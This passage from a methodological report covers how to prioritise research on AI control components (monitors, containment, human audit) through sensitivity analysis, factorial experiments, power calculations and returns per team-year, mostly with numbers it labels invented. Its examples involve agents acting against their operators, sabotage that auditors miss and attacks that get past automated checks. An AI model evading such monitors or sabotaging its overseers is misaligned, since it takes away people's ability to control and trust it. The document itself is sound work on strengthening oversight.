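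Importance measures also leave out cost. PTC, a software company, warns users of its reliability tools that a slight improvement to a turbine blade is likely to cost far more than a better O-ring. Improvements also tend to be cheaper early in a component's development. PTC therefore advises using importance measures as a guide to which components to consider, not as a decision rule.

### Global sensitivity analysis

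Every method so far starts from one set of values and changes one input at a time. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) report in *sensobol* that most published sensitivity analyses still work this way, even though such analyses explore only a small part of the possible combinations and can't detect interactions between inputs.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, over ranges that reflect how unsure the evaluators are about each one. It measures how much of the uncertainty in R comes from each input. The standard tools are Sobol indices.

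Suppose the evaluators have barely tested containment and think c could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. They have tested the monitor thoroughly and place d between 0.43 and 0.53. They place h between 0.8 and 1. These ranges are invented too. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates R, and repeats this thousands of times. The results average 0.28, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

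The first-order index for containment is the share of this variation that comes from c alone. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fix c at one value and average R over all the values of d and h.
2. Repeat this for every value of c in its range, and find the variance of the averages.
3. Divide by the total variance of R.

In symbols, S_c = Var[E(R | c)] / Var(R), where E is the average. As c rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the average of R falls from 0.40 to 0.17. As d or h rises through its range, the average falls only from about 0.31 to 0.26. Containment therefore accounts for about 92% of the variance, and the monitor and auditors for about 4% each.

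The total index also includes interactions, the effects that c has only in combination with other inputs. It is the variance in R that remains when d and h are fixed, averaged over all the values of d and h and divided by the total variance of R: T_c = E[Var(R | d, h)] / Var(R). An input's total index minus its first-order index measures its interactions.

*Sobol indices for two invented states of knowledge*

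| Input | First-order, narrow ranges | Total, narrow ranges | First-order, all inputs from 0 to 1 | Total, all inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment (c) | 92% | 92% | 74% | 81% |
| Monitor (d) | 4% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Auditors (h) | 4% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

Interactions hardly matter with the narrow ranges. The last two columns show the results if nobody has measured anything and each input could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The monitor's total index is then almost twice its first-order index, because a monitor's value depends heavily on whether containment has failed and whether auditors recognise what it flags.

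*Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) explains that the first-order index identifies the input whose exact value, if known, would most reduce the uncertainty. The total index identifies inputs that the analyst can safely ignore, because an input with a total index near zero has almost no effect, alone or through interactions, over the range considered. A low first-order index is not enough to rule an input out, since the input might still matter through its interactions.

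Neither index shows which component is most worth improving. In the example, containment accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in R, yet the step that raises δ to 2.5 beats the step on containment whenever c is below about 0.67, which is most of its range. The high index is a reason to test containment more carefully, which doesn't require improving the sandbox. If evaluators had measured d exactly, its Sobol indices would be zero, because a known number adds no uncertainty, but a perfect monitor would still remove 82% of the risk. A planner who allocated research money by Sobol index would therefore tend to neglect components known to be bad.

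Even a planner who uses the indices only to decide what to measure can choose the wrong thing. Measuring c precisely would shrink the standard deviation of R from about 0.07 to 0.02, which would help someone decide whether the design is safe enough to deploy, but it would seldom change which improvement to make first.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists two conditions for using Sobol indices, that the model must produce a single number and that its inputs must be independent. Control evaluations don't easily meet either condition. They produce both a usefulness score and a safety score, so the planner must either hold usefulness fixed or combine the two with a weight such as λ. The evaluators' errors are also probably not independent. If their test attempts were cruder than real ones, they would overestimate c, d and h together. If the three inputs in the example rose and fell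 together through their narrow ranges, the standard deviation of R would be about 0.09 instead of 0.07, and there would be no unique way to divide the variance among them.

The analysis also requires many runs, about r(p + 2), where p is the number of inputs and r is the number of random samples. Three inputs and 1,000 samples require about 5,000 runs. That is easy with a one-line formula, but far too many when each run is a full control evaluation with hundreds of agent tasks. Engineers with the same problem fit a fast approximation to a limited number of runs and analyse the approximation instead. The formula for R can serve as that approximation, provided it fits the evaluations it replaces.

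### What AI risk models have found so far

AI researchers have begun to use these methods, mostly to study how criminals and states might misuse AI in cyberattacks. Their models describe human attackers helped by AI, not an AI agent working against its operators, so the results don't transfer directly to control. But they are a test of whether sensitivity analysis gives clear answers when the inputs are real estimates rather than invented numbers.

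Touzet and colleagues argue that quantifying each step of a risk scenario helps show where to develop mitigations first. Murray and colleagues, also from SaferAI, separate choosing mitigations from choosing what to measure next. They choose mitigations by looking for bottlenecks, meaning steps that limit a whole route to harm. To decide what to measure, they use sensitivity analysis to find the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of risk. They also suggest looking for the expert disagreement that most affects the result, since settling it may have a high value of information (how much resolving an uncertainty is likely to improve a decision).

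SaferAI then applied the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The model for each kind multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors in one model. For the other eight, the team used estimates from a language model playing five different experts.

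To see which factor drove the change in risk, the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When a model only multiplies its factors, the method reduces to comparing logarithms. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and made each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, risk would triple. The number of attackers would account for 63% of the increase, because log 2 is 63% of log 3.

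No factor was the main contributor overall. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, but otherwise the results varied so much that a factor could be crucial in one scenario and have a negligible or even negative effect in another. The finer breakdown by stage of attack was not much clearer. The report's summary lists three stages where AI helps attackers most, but its detailed results list five and show no consistent pattern.

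The team also used Borgonovo indices to find which factor contributed most to the uncertainty. These indices compare the whole distribution of possible risk with the distribution after fixing one factor. They suit the problem better than variance-based Sobol indices, since Puy and colleagues caution that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are highly skewed, as estimates of cyber damage often are. All four factors contributed about equally, so the analysis did not show funders which one to measure next.

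Some of the apparent effects may come from the estimation method. In a few scenarios, current AI seemed to lower the risk. The team thinks this happened partly because the language model's estimates treated current tools as a hindrance to some attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original data supported, which lowered the averages. In the one scenario estimated by both human experts and the language model, the experts' estimates of the rise in risk were much larger, by more than a factor of ten in places.

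Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but think the results can help with relative judgements such as setting priorities. That is reasonable in principle but less convincing for these results, because the rankings changed between scenarios. The Shapley values also explain why AI raised the risk, but they don't show which defence would lower it most. The models leave out most of what defenders might do in response.

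Experts' ranges are a weak point for any global analysis because the indices depend on them entirely. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts probably had little sense of how uncertain they were, and an overconfident expert on containment would make containment look more certain than it is.

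A sensitivity analysis can also miss the assumptions that matter most for the decision. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) presents a model for scoring the risks of employees using their own AI tools at work. The model's general trends held when the authors varied several of the weights they had chosen. But they did not vary the weights for how well each family of mitigations performs, leaving that for future work. A planner would need to vary those weights before choosing between mitigations.

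*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. An analyst could change the probabilities at the start of the network to see which defence reduces risk most, and could set limits for individual factors that give warning before total risk becomes intolerable. The values needed to bring R down to 0.2 in the baseline are limits of this kind. The paper includes a case study of phishing but no measured ranking of defences. It acknowledges that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that practical networks simplify heavily, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to create demand for security products.

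The most direct evidence that a diagnosis can guide mitigation comes from a study closer to control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) scored 13 models on three broad factors and multiplied the scores. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in simulated high-risk scenarios. The study then retrained one model in several ways. Training on every kind of unwanted motive measured cut the failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25. Training only on the kinds where the model had scored badly achieved the same reduction, but lowered scores on general ability tests by about half a point instead of nearly three. Training on the single worst kind cut the failure rate only to 0.28.

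This is encouraging because a planner who followed the diagnosis would have lost no safety and kept more usefulness. The result also suggests that working only on the top-ranked weakness can miss much of the gain. But the experiment covered one model, and Huang and colleagues did not compare their selection with a random selection of the same size. Some of the general ability may have been preserved simply because the model was trained on fewer things.

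## Running experiments that improve one component at a time

The formula for R predicts that doubling the audit budget in the baseline design will cut residual risk from 0.285 to 0.231. A planner can test this prediction with a marginal-improvement experiment, in which evaluators rerun the control evaluation after improving one component by a known amount. A rerun can reveal effects that the formula leaves out, such as auditors making more mistakes when they review more cases. But it takes far more work than a calculation, and its result is noisy. All figures for the example design are calculated from invented inputs.

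### The procedure

The experiment has five steps:

1. Fix the tasks and a usefulness target for every run.
2. Choose an increment for each component, and make the increments comparable in size.
3. Improve one component, then reset the thresholds so that the design still meets the usefulness target and the audit budget.
4. Let the simulated adversary adjust to the new safeguards.
5. Rerun the evaluation and report the change in residual risk with a confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is.

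Without the third step, evaluators might credit a monitor with an improvement when it had only become stricter. The fourth matters because attempts designed for the old safeguards can make the new ones look better than they are. The adversary also needs the same time to prepare against the baseline design, or evaluators can't tell whether risk changed because of the safeguard or the extra preparation. Running the old attempts against the new safeguards is also useful, because comparing the results with those from the new attempts shows how much of the gain disappears when the adversary responds. A component that loses most of its gain this way is a poor target for research.

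Evaluators need to test a better component before anyone has done the research to produce it. They can sometimes borrow one that is too expensive for everyday use, such as a much larger model as the monitor. They can also simulate a better monitor. Because they know which attempts are harmful, they can add 0.5 to the suspicion score of each, which raises δ from 2 to 2.5. This assumes that the monitor improves equally on all harmful attempts, but a real one might improve mostly on crude attempts that containment blocks anyway. Rerunning the evaluation with a perfect component instead is a ceiling test.

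Removing a component is easier than improving it, but the effect of removal doesn't show how much an improvement would help. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) surveyed 19 layered defences for AI systems and found that the developers of 16 had measured the parts by removing or isolating them. In the paper's own system, removing a stage and improving it gave very different estimates of its importance. Replacing the stage's classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the results, because the stage could affect only a few decisions.

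Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that improved one component. Auto mode is an automated check that blocks risky actions by the company's coding agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then retested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

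The result on the unseen set is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch known examples. But both versions faced the same attacks, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if an adversary adapted. Anthropic also didn't report how often each version blocked harmless actions, so some of the gain could have come from making the check stricter, which would make the system less useful.

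### Choosing comparable increments

An increment should change one input and hold the others fixed.

*Increments for the example design (invented figures)*

| Component | Increment | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Catches 67% of harmful attempts instead of 48% | Share of ordinary activity flagged |
| Containment | Blocks 60% of harmful attempts instead of 50% | Share of legitimate work completed |
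| Human audit: minutes | A review takes 10 minutes instead of 20 | Accuracy and total reviewer hours |
| Human audit: accuracy | Auditors recognise 95% of harmful cases instead of 90% | Minutes per case and share of harmless cases rejected |

Human audit again needs two rows. With a fixed number of reviewer hours, halving the minutes per case doubles the audit budget from 2% to 4%. But if the faster pace lowered accuracy from 90% to below about 72%, the larger budget would no longer reduce residual risk.

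Evaluators also need to record how many harmless cases auditors reject, because an auditor who rejected everything would count as recognising every harmful attempt. With a 2% audit budget, rejecting every audited case would stop only 2% of ordinary activity, but more useful work could be lost if one rejected action ruined a whole task.

Evaluators can put increments on a common scale in three ways:

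- **Money:** They can give each component whatever the same sum would buy, such as computing for the monitor, engineers for containment or wages for reviewers. This favours improvements that are already for sale.
- **Labour:** They can ask specialists what one team could deliver in three months. This suits research better but depends on forecasts of the team's progress.
- **Time:** They can compare each component with its version from a year ago, while keeping the other safeguards as they are now. This requires no forecast, but it rewards components that laboratories have already worked on heavily, where the easiest gains may be gone.

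None of these scales is neutral, so it is worth checking whether the ranking survives a change from one to another.

Evaluators should also make easy improvements to every component before they measure the baseline. Chally and Jenish (2026), in *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, improved the average performance of eight monitors just by changing how they requested the scores. A planner who saw only the original scores might have funded a research programme to fix a weakness that better instructions could partly remove. Anthropic likewise strengthened auto mode mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. If evaluators tune only the component they know best, the neglected components will appear to have more room for improvement than they really do.

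### How well people review AI work

Recent studies suggest that reviewers often miss problems, and that making them faster doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. One of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that explicitly stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Faster review would still be valuable in the example design, where extra audit budget is worth more than extra accuracy.

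Anthropic tested how often people reject a dangerous command during routine approval. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The company was testing its own product against human review, and the testers were working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects. The result is a poor estimate of h because the testers were approving a stream of mostly harmless requests, whereas an auditor examines cases that a monitor has already flagged. But the decline over a session suggests that auditors may miss more if they are each given more cases.

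In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a mistake passed the visible checks, participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. They were highly confident in 79% of the cases they got wrong, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to decide which reviews need a second look.

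Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they resolved the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others. People who notice a mistake also need time to fix it, so this difference doesn't show that more time would have helped. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks and rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. If an experiment tested a new review tool on easier tasks, or always in the second round, the tool could easily seem to improve the success rate even if it had no effect.

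*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to a control audit. A human researcher carried out AI safety projects honestly and also produced deliberately corrupted versions. Twenty-five auditors then completed 104 audits, with up to 90 minutes for each and help from AI tools. They rated corruption as at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 audits of corrupted projects, but also in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.59, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of opportunities.

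If auditors in the example recognised harmful cases as often as these auditors flagged corrupted projects, h would be about 0.55, slightly below the pessimistic value in the earlier ceiling test. That figure may not hold in other settings, because one researcher produced all the corrupted work and judging a whole research project is probably harder than judging a single flagged action. Still, the study suggests that evaluators should measure h before assuming that auditors are reliable.

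Shenoy and colleagues also recorded the auditors' answers after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The area under the curve rose from 0.51 to 0.59, but the interval for this change included zero. Dividing the time among several people looked more promising, as three 30-minute audits together scored 39% for identifying serious flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute audit. This could improve accuracy without using more reviewer time. However, the combined score assumes that somebody could pick out the correct diagnoses from all the suggestions, and the auditors knew throughout that they had 90 minutes.

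*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's tendency to over-rely on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. An experiment that improves only the audit should therefore use the operator's own auditors, case types and working hours where possible.

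### Interactions between improvements

The value of an improvement depends on how good the other components are, so evaluators may need a factorial design, which tests the old and new versions of each component in every combination.

*Residual risk for two improvements, calculated from the invented baseline*

| | Audit budget 2% | Audit budget 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Present monitor (δ = 2) | 0.285 | 0.231 |
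| Better monitor (δ = 2.5) | 0.197 | 0.152 |

The better monitor and the larger budget together cut R by 0.133, less than the 0.141 obtained by adding their separate gains. Both work by sending more harmful attempts to audit, so each leaves fewer for the other to send. By contrast, the better monitor and more accurate auditors together cut R by 0.104, more than the 0.099 sum of their separate gains, because the better monitor gives the auditors more harmful attempts to recognise.

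These interactions are small, but real ones can be much larger. In a test of layered defences for a document-search system, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that one layer contributed 0.435 alone but only 0.148 when a second was active, because the first was removing material that the second would have rejected anyway. Which number a planner needs depends on whether the deployed design will include the second layer.

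A factorial design also uses data efficiently. If evaluators run 270 attempts in each of the four cells above, they can estimate the monitor's average effect by comparing 540 attempts with 540. However, the number of combinations doubles with every added component, so four improvements require 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) started from a standard shortcut that tests four parts of a coding agent's set-up with eight carefully chosen combinations instead of all 16. This separates the effect of each part from the effects of pairs, but it can't fully separate the effects of different pairs from one another.

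Detecting a small interaction is usually impractical. Evaluators would need about 70,000 attempts per cell to distinguish 0.133 from 0.141, but fewer than 100 to detect an interaction as large as the one in the document-search test. A sensible approach is to run a factorial design when two components seem to serve the same function, and to rely on the formula otherwise.

### How many attempts an answer takes

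Doubling the audit budget should raise the monitor's catch rate, d, from 48% to 60%. To check this, evaluators first decide how often they are willing to be wrong. The usual choices are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of harmful attempts needed in each arm of the experiment is then approximately

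n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and 7.85 comes from the choices of significance and power. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to plan comparisons of language models.

Telling 48% from 60% takes about 270 attempts per arm, but telling 48% from 51% takes over 4,000, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. These must be attempts that get past containment, since d describes only those. Containment in the example blocks half, so evaluators would have to start with about 540 attempts per arm to get 270. If they measured only the final residual risk, they would need about 1,030 per arm, because chance variation in containment and audit would add noise.

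A sample large enough to detect a gain may still be too small to rank it against other gains. With 270 attempts per arm, a measured gain of 12 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points. That corresponds to a fall in residual risk of 0.016 to 0.092, a range that includes the calculated gains from the monitor and containment steps.

Evaluators also need many ordinary cases to set the monitor's threshold. If they set it to flag 2% of 500 ordinary cases, only ten will lie above it, and the true share of ordinary activity flagged could easily be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.2%. The catch rate could then be anywhere from 34% to 56%, an error almost as large as the improvement they are trying to measure. With 10,000 ordinary cases, the catch rate's range narrows to 45% to 50%.

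#### Pairing

Evaluators need far fewer attempts if they show the same ones to both monitors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error as the square root of Var(differences)/n, where the differences are between the two monitors' results on each attempt and n is the number of attempts. Suppose 14% of attempts are caught only by the new monitor and 2% only by the old one. Evaluators would need only about 85 attempts to detect the 12-point gain, instead of a separate set of 270 for each monitor. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that pairing results this way can reveal differences several times smaller.

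Pairing helps less when the two arms' successes and failures are unrelated. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. The two agreed so little beyond chance that pairing barely improves the precision of the comparison. The paired counts are still useful because they show that testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands. As a second check behind auto mode, testers would have added even less than their average suggests.

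Pairing is also harder when the adversary adapts, because the attempts then differ between arms. Evaluators can still pair by task, which removes the noise from some tasks being easier to attack than others.

#### Clustering

Several attempts on the same task provide less information than the same number on different tasks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against chatbot misuse, the harmful behaviour being tested accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. If evaluators make m attempts on each task and the correlation within a task is ρ, they need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many attempts for the same precision as they would with independent attempts.

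For example, 270 attempts could consist of ten on each of 27 tasks. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5 (an invented figure), they would be worth only about 49 independent attempts. Even unlimited attempts at those 27 tasks would be worth no more than 54. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports this problem in a test of coding tools, where 13 repeats of each task inflated the required sample by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4. The original power calculation no longer applied because it had treated the repeats as independent. The paper concludes that more tasks would have helped, but more repeats would not.

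Evaluators often underestimate their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If they are 50% too small, an interval reported as 4 to 20 points should run from −4 to 28. The same paper guards against this by comparing two samples from an unchanged system. If evaluators compare pairs of baseline runs and often find a "significant" difference, their intervals are too narrow.

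### Picking the largest measured gain

A planner who tests several improvements and picks the one with the largest measured gain will tend to overestimate it, since good luck helps an improvement come first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overestimate, which in simplified notation is

(1 − s)σκ

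where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, s is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates. For four candidates, κ is about 1.03.

If four improvements all truly raised the catch rate by 12 points, s would be zero. With 270 attempts per arm and a shared baseline, the measured gains would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The improvement with the largest measured gain would show about 15 points on average, and the planner would have no good reason to prefer it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that this upward bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the candidates are nearly tied.

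*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) looked for the same bias in 14 rankings of AI models and estimated that it inflated the top scores by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. A planner can similarly use one set of tasks to choose an improvement and another to estimate its gain. Splitting the tasks leaves fewer for each stage, so it is most worthwhile when the candidates are close. According to *Valuing Winners*, some statistical corrections overcorrect when candidates are nearly tied and are usually unnecessary when one is clearly ahead.

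Pre-registration helps prevent evaluators from trying many versions of an experiment and reporting only the most impressive. Before the first run, evaluators publish the tasks, increments, usefulness target, number of attempts and main measure of success. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues convincingly that low cost makes this more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a good result, though some researchers argue that it is pointless for experiments that cost a dollar and take thirty seconds. Evaluators may still explore if they label those findings as exploratory.

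A planner who must fund something does not always need a statistically significant winner. In the example, the better monitor catches 67.2% of attempts and the larger audit budget catches 59.8%. With 270 independent attempts per arm, the difference would be significant only about 43% of the time, but the better monitor would have the higher measured catch rate about 96% of the time. If clustering reduced the sample to the equivalent of 49 independent attempts per arm, the 96% would fall to 78%, and running more tasks would probably be worthwhile. The containment step and the larger audit budget have nearly equal residual risks, 0.228 and 0.231. Telling them apart would take about 300,000 attempts per arm, but choosing the wrong one would add only 0.003 to the residual risk.

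## Turning a component's gain into a return on research effort

In the example design, a better monitor cut residual risk by 0.087, tighter containment by 0.057 and a doubled audit budget by 0.054. To turn a gain, G, into a return on research, the planner needs four more estimates for each improvement:

- p, the chance that a team achieves it
- T, the number of team-years the attempt takes
- q, the chance that somebody else would achieve it in the same period anyway
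- L, the number of years for which it stays useful

The return per team-year is then

G × p × (1 − q) / T

and multiplying by L gives the total benefit over the improvement's lifetime. The simplest case is one in which every attempt takes one team one year and nobody else is trying.

*Returns per team-year, calculated from invented gains and chances*

| Improvement | Gain | Chance of success | Return per team-year |
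|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitor: δ from 2 to 2.5 | 0.087 | 40% | 0.035 |
| Cheaper audit: half the cost per review | 0.054 | 80% | 0.043 |
| Tighter containment: c from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.057 | 60% | 0.034 |

The monitor had the largest raw gain, but audit now ranks first. The probabilities of success are invented and reflect the assumption that halving the cost of a review, which doubles the audit budget, is a fairly safe engineering project.

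The other estimates can change the order again. If the monitor took two years instead of one, its return would halve to 0.017. Large costs other than salaries can also change the order, so a planner who is short of money rather than researchers should divide by total cost instead of team-years.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests asking how likely it is that someone else would step in. This could matter a lot for audit, because any company that pays reviewers has a commercial reason to make reviews quicker. If there were a 50% chance that others would halve the cost anyway, the return on audit would fall to 0.022, the lowest of the three. Audit would lose its lead at a 19% chance, provided nobody else was working on the monitor.

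Accounting for how long each component lasts could favour containment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor needs replacing after one year because the agents it watches have changed, while a review tool lasts two years and a sandbox three. The totals would then be 0.035 for the monitor, 0.086 for audit and 0.102 for containment.

A single probability of success also leaves out partial successes, which matter most for ambitious projects. Suppose the monitor team has a 40% chance of reaching a δ of 2.5 and another 40% chance of reaching 2.2. The partial success would be worth 0.036, which raises the monitor's return from 0.035 to 0.049, above audit's. But the audit team might also partly succeed. If it always raised the budget to at least 3%, its return would also be 0.049.

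### How fragile the order is

Changing one chance by 15 or 20 percentage points is enough to put a different component first.

*Returns per team-year after changing one invented chance*

| Change | Monitor | Audit | Containment | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.034 | Audit |
| Monitor's chance rises from 40% to 55% | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.034 | Monitor |
| Audit's chance falls from 80% to 60% | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.034 | Monitor |
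| Containment's chance rises from 60% to 80% | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.046 | Containment |

Suppose the planner thinks each chance could be anywhere within 20 points of its estimate, with every value equally likely. Audit would then have the highest return 64% of the time, the monitor 24% and containment 12%. The order changes this easily because the returns are close together, which also means that a wrong choice would lose little. Learning the true chances before choosing would raise the expected return only from 0.043 to 0.045, so it would not be worth much of a team-year.

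This reassurance depends on the estimates being roughly right, and there is evidence that researchers are bad at predicting research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers and asked panels of five which of two ideas, from a topic they knew, had done better on a set of benchmarks. The panels' majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, which is about chance. Even the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, averaged only 60%. With so few pairs, the panels' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, but even 64% would be unimpressive.

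AI models can do better after training on past results. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 scored 64.4% on the same pairs and 77% on a larger test set, while the models Wen and colleagues tested without this training did little better than chance. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar pattern on different pairs. Their small fine-tuned model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

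Picking the better of two finished ideas is a different task from estimating whether a team will finish in a year. The training data also came from published results, which tend to leave out projects that failed completely. A planner would also need records of those failures to train an AI forecaster for safety research.

A planner who doubts the forecasts should move them closer together. The three chances of success in the example average 60%. If the planner moved each a third of the way towards that average, the monitor would return 0.041 and audit 0.040. If the planner gave every project the same chance, the projects would rank by raw gain, with the monitor well ahead. Audit leads only if the planner has good reason to think it is much easier. The record of similar projects is a good source of evidence for this, such as how many past attempts to speed up reviews succeeded within a year.

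### Diminishing returns

A return per team-year estimates what the next team would achieve, and later teams may achieve less. The audit budget is a useful example because the formula for d gives the benefit of each successive doubling of the budget.

*Successive doublings of the audit budget, calculated from the invented baseline*

| Audit budget | Share of harmful attempts sent to audit (d) | Residual risk | Fall from the last doubling |
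|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.48 | 0.285 | |
| 4% | 0.60 | 0.231 | 0.054 |
| 8% | 0.72 | 0.174 | 0.057 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 0.121 | 0.053 |
| 32% | 0.94 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Each doubling of the budget between 2% and 16% adds about 12 percentage points to d, so d rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the budget. An operator who hires more reviewers therefore gets steeply diminishing returns. The first doubling requires as many new reviewers as the operator already has, the second requires twice that number and the third four times. Each extra percentage point of budget reduces residual risk by 0.027 in the first doubling, 0.014 in the second and 0.007 in the third.

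Research on faster audits works differently, because each halving of review time doubles the number of audits the same reviewers can do. Cutting a review from 20 minutes to 10 is worth about as much as cutting it from 10 to 5. Returns diminish only if each halving is harder than the last, which seems likely because there is a limit to how fast a person can read.

The other components follow different patterns. Successive increases of 0.5 in the monitor's δ cut residual risk by 0.087, 0.070 and 0.044. Each ten-point increase in containment cuts it by 0.057, but each new restriction will probably reduce usefulness more than the last because it blocks more legitimate work.

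Returns also diminish when teams pursue the same goal. If two teams independently tried to halve the cost of a review, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 96%. The second team would lower expected residual risk by only another 0.009. If that team worked on the monitor instead, it would lower the risk by another 0.032, even after allowing for the overlap between a better monitor and a larger budget.

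The starting budget matters even more. At 0.01%, which is closer to what the largest laboratories review, doubling the budget raises d only from about 4% to 6%. With the other inputs and the chances of success unchanged, the returns would be about 0.058 for containment, 0.012 for the monitor and 0.007 for audit, which had the highest return at 2%. A planner should therefore calculate returns at the budget an operator has, or will have when the research is finished.

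#### Returns across a whole field

In an essay for Oxford University's former Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a general reason to expect returns to grow with the logarithm of effort. Suppose a field contains many separate problems at different levels of difficulty, with each level needing about ten times as much work per problem as the one before. Suppose also that each level has about as many problems, and that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers who solve the easiest problems first will get about the same total benefit from each level, but will need about ten times as much work to get it. Every doubling of total effort therefore produces about the same benefit, and the value of one more team is inversely proportional to the work already done.

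The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. It is also unreliable near the beginning or end of a field, as Cotton-Barratt points out. AI control is young, so the first few teams on a neglected component might do better or worse than the logarithm predicts.

Cotton-Barratt expects a similar pattern for a single problem of unknown difficulty, so planners can roughly estimate the chance of solving it. Suppose the better monitor could take anywhere from 0.1 to 32 team-years, and the planner considers each doubling equally likely to include the effort required. The chance of success within one team-year is then log(1/0.1) / log(32/0.1), or about 40%. A second team-year adds only 12 percentage points. If the first year fails, the problem is probably hard, and the planner should lower the expected return on the next year.

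### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Planners often lack a measured gain, particularly when they are comparing whole areas of research. A common substitute is to score each area for importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, which calls the first two scale and solvability, defines the factors so that their product is the good done by one extra person or dollar:

- Importance is the good done by solving the whole problem.
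- Tractability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort going into it.
- Neglectedness is how much one extra person or dollar increases that effort, in proportion to the present total.

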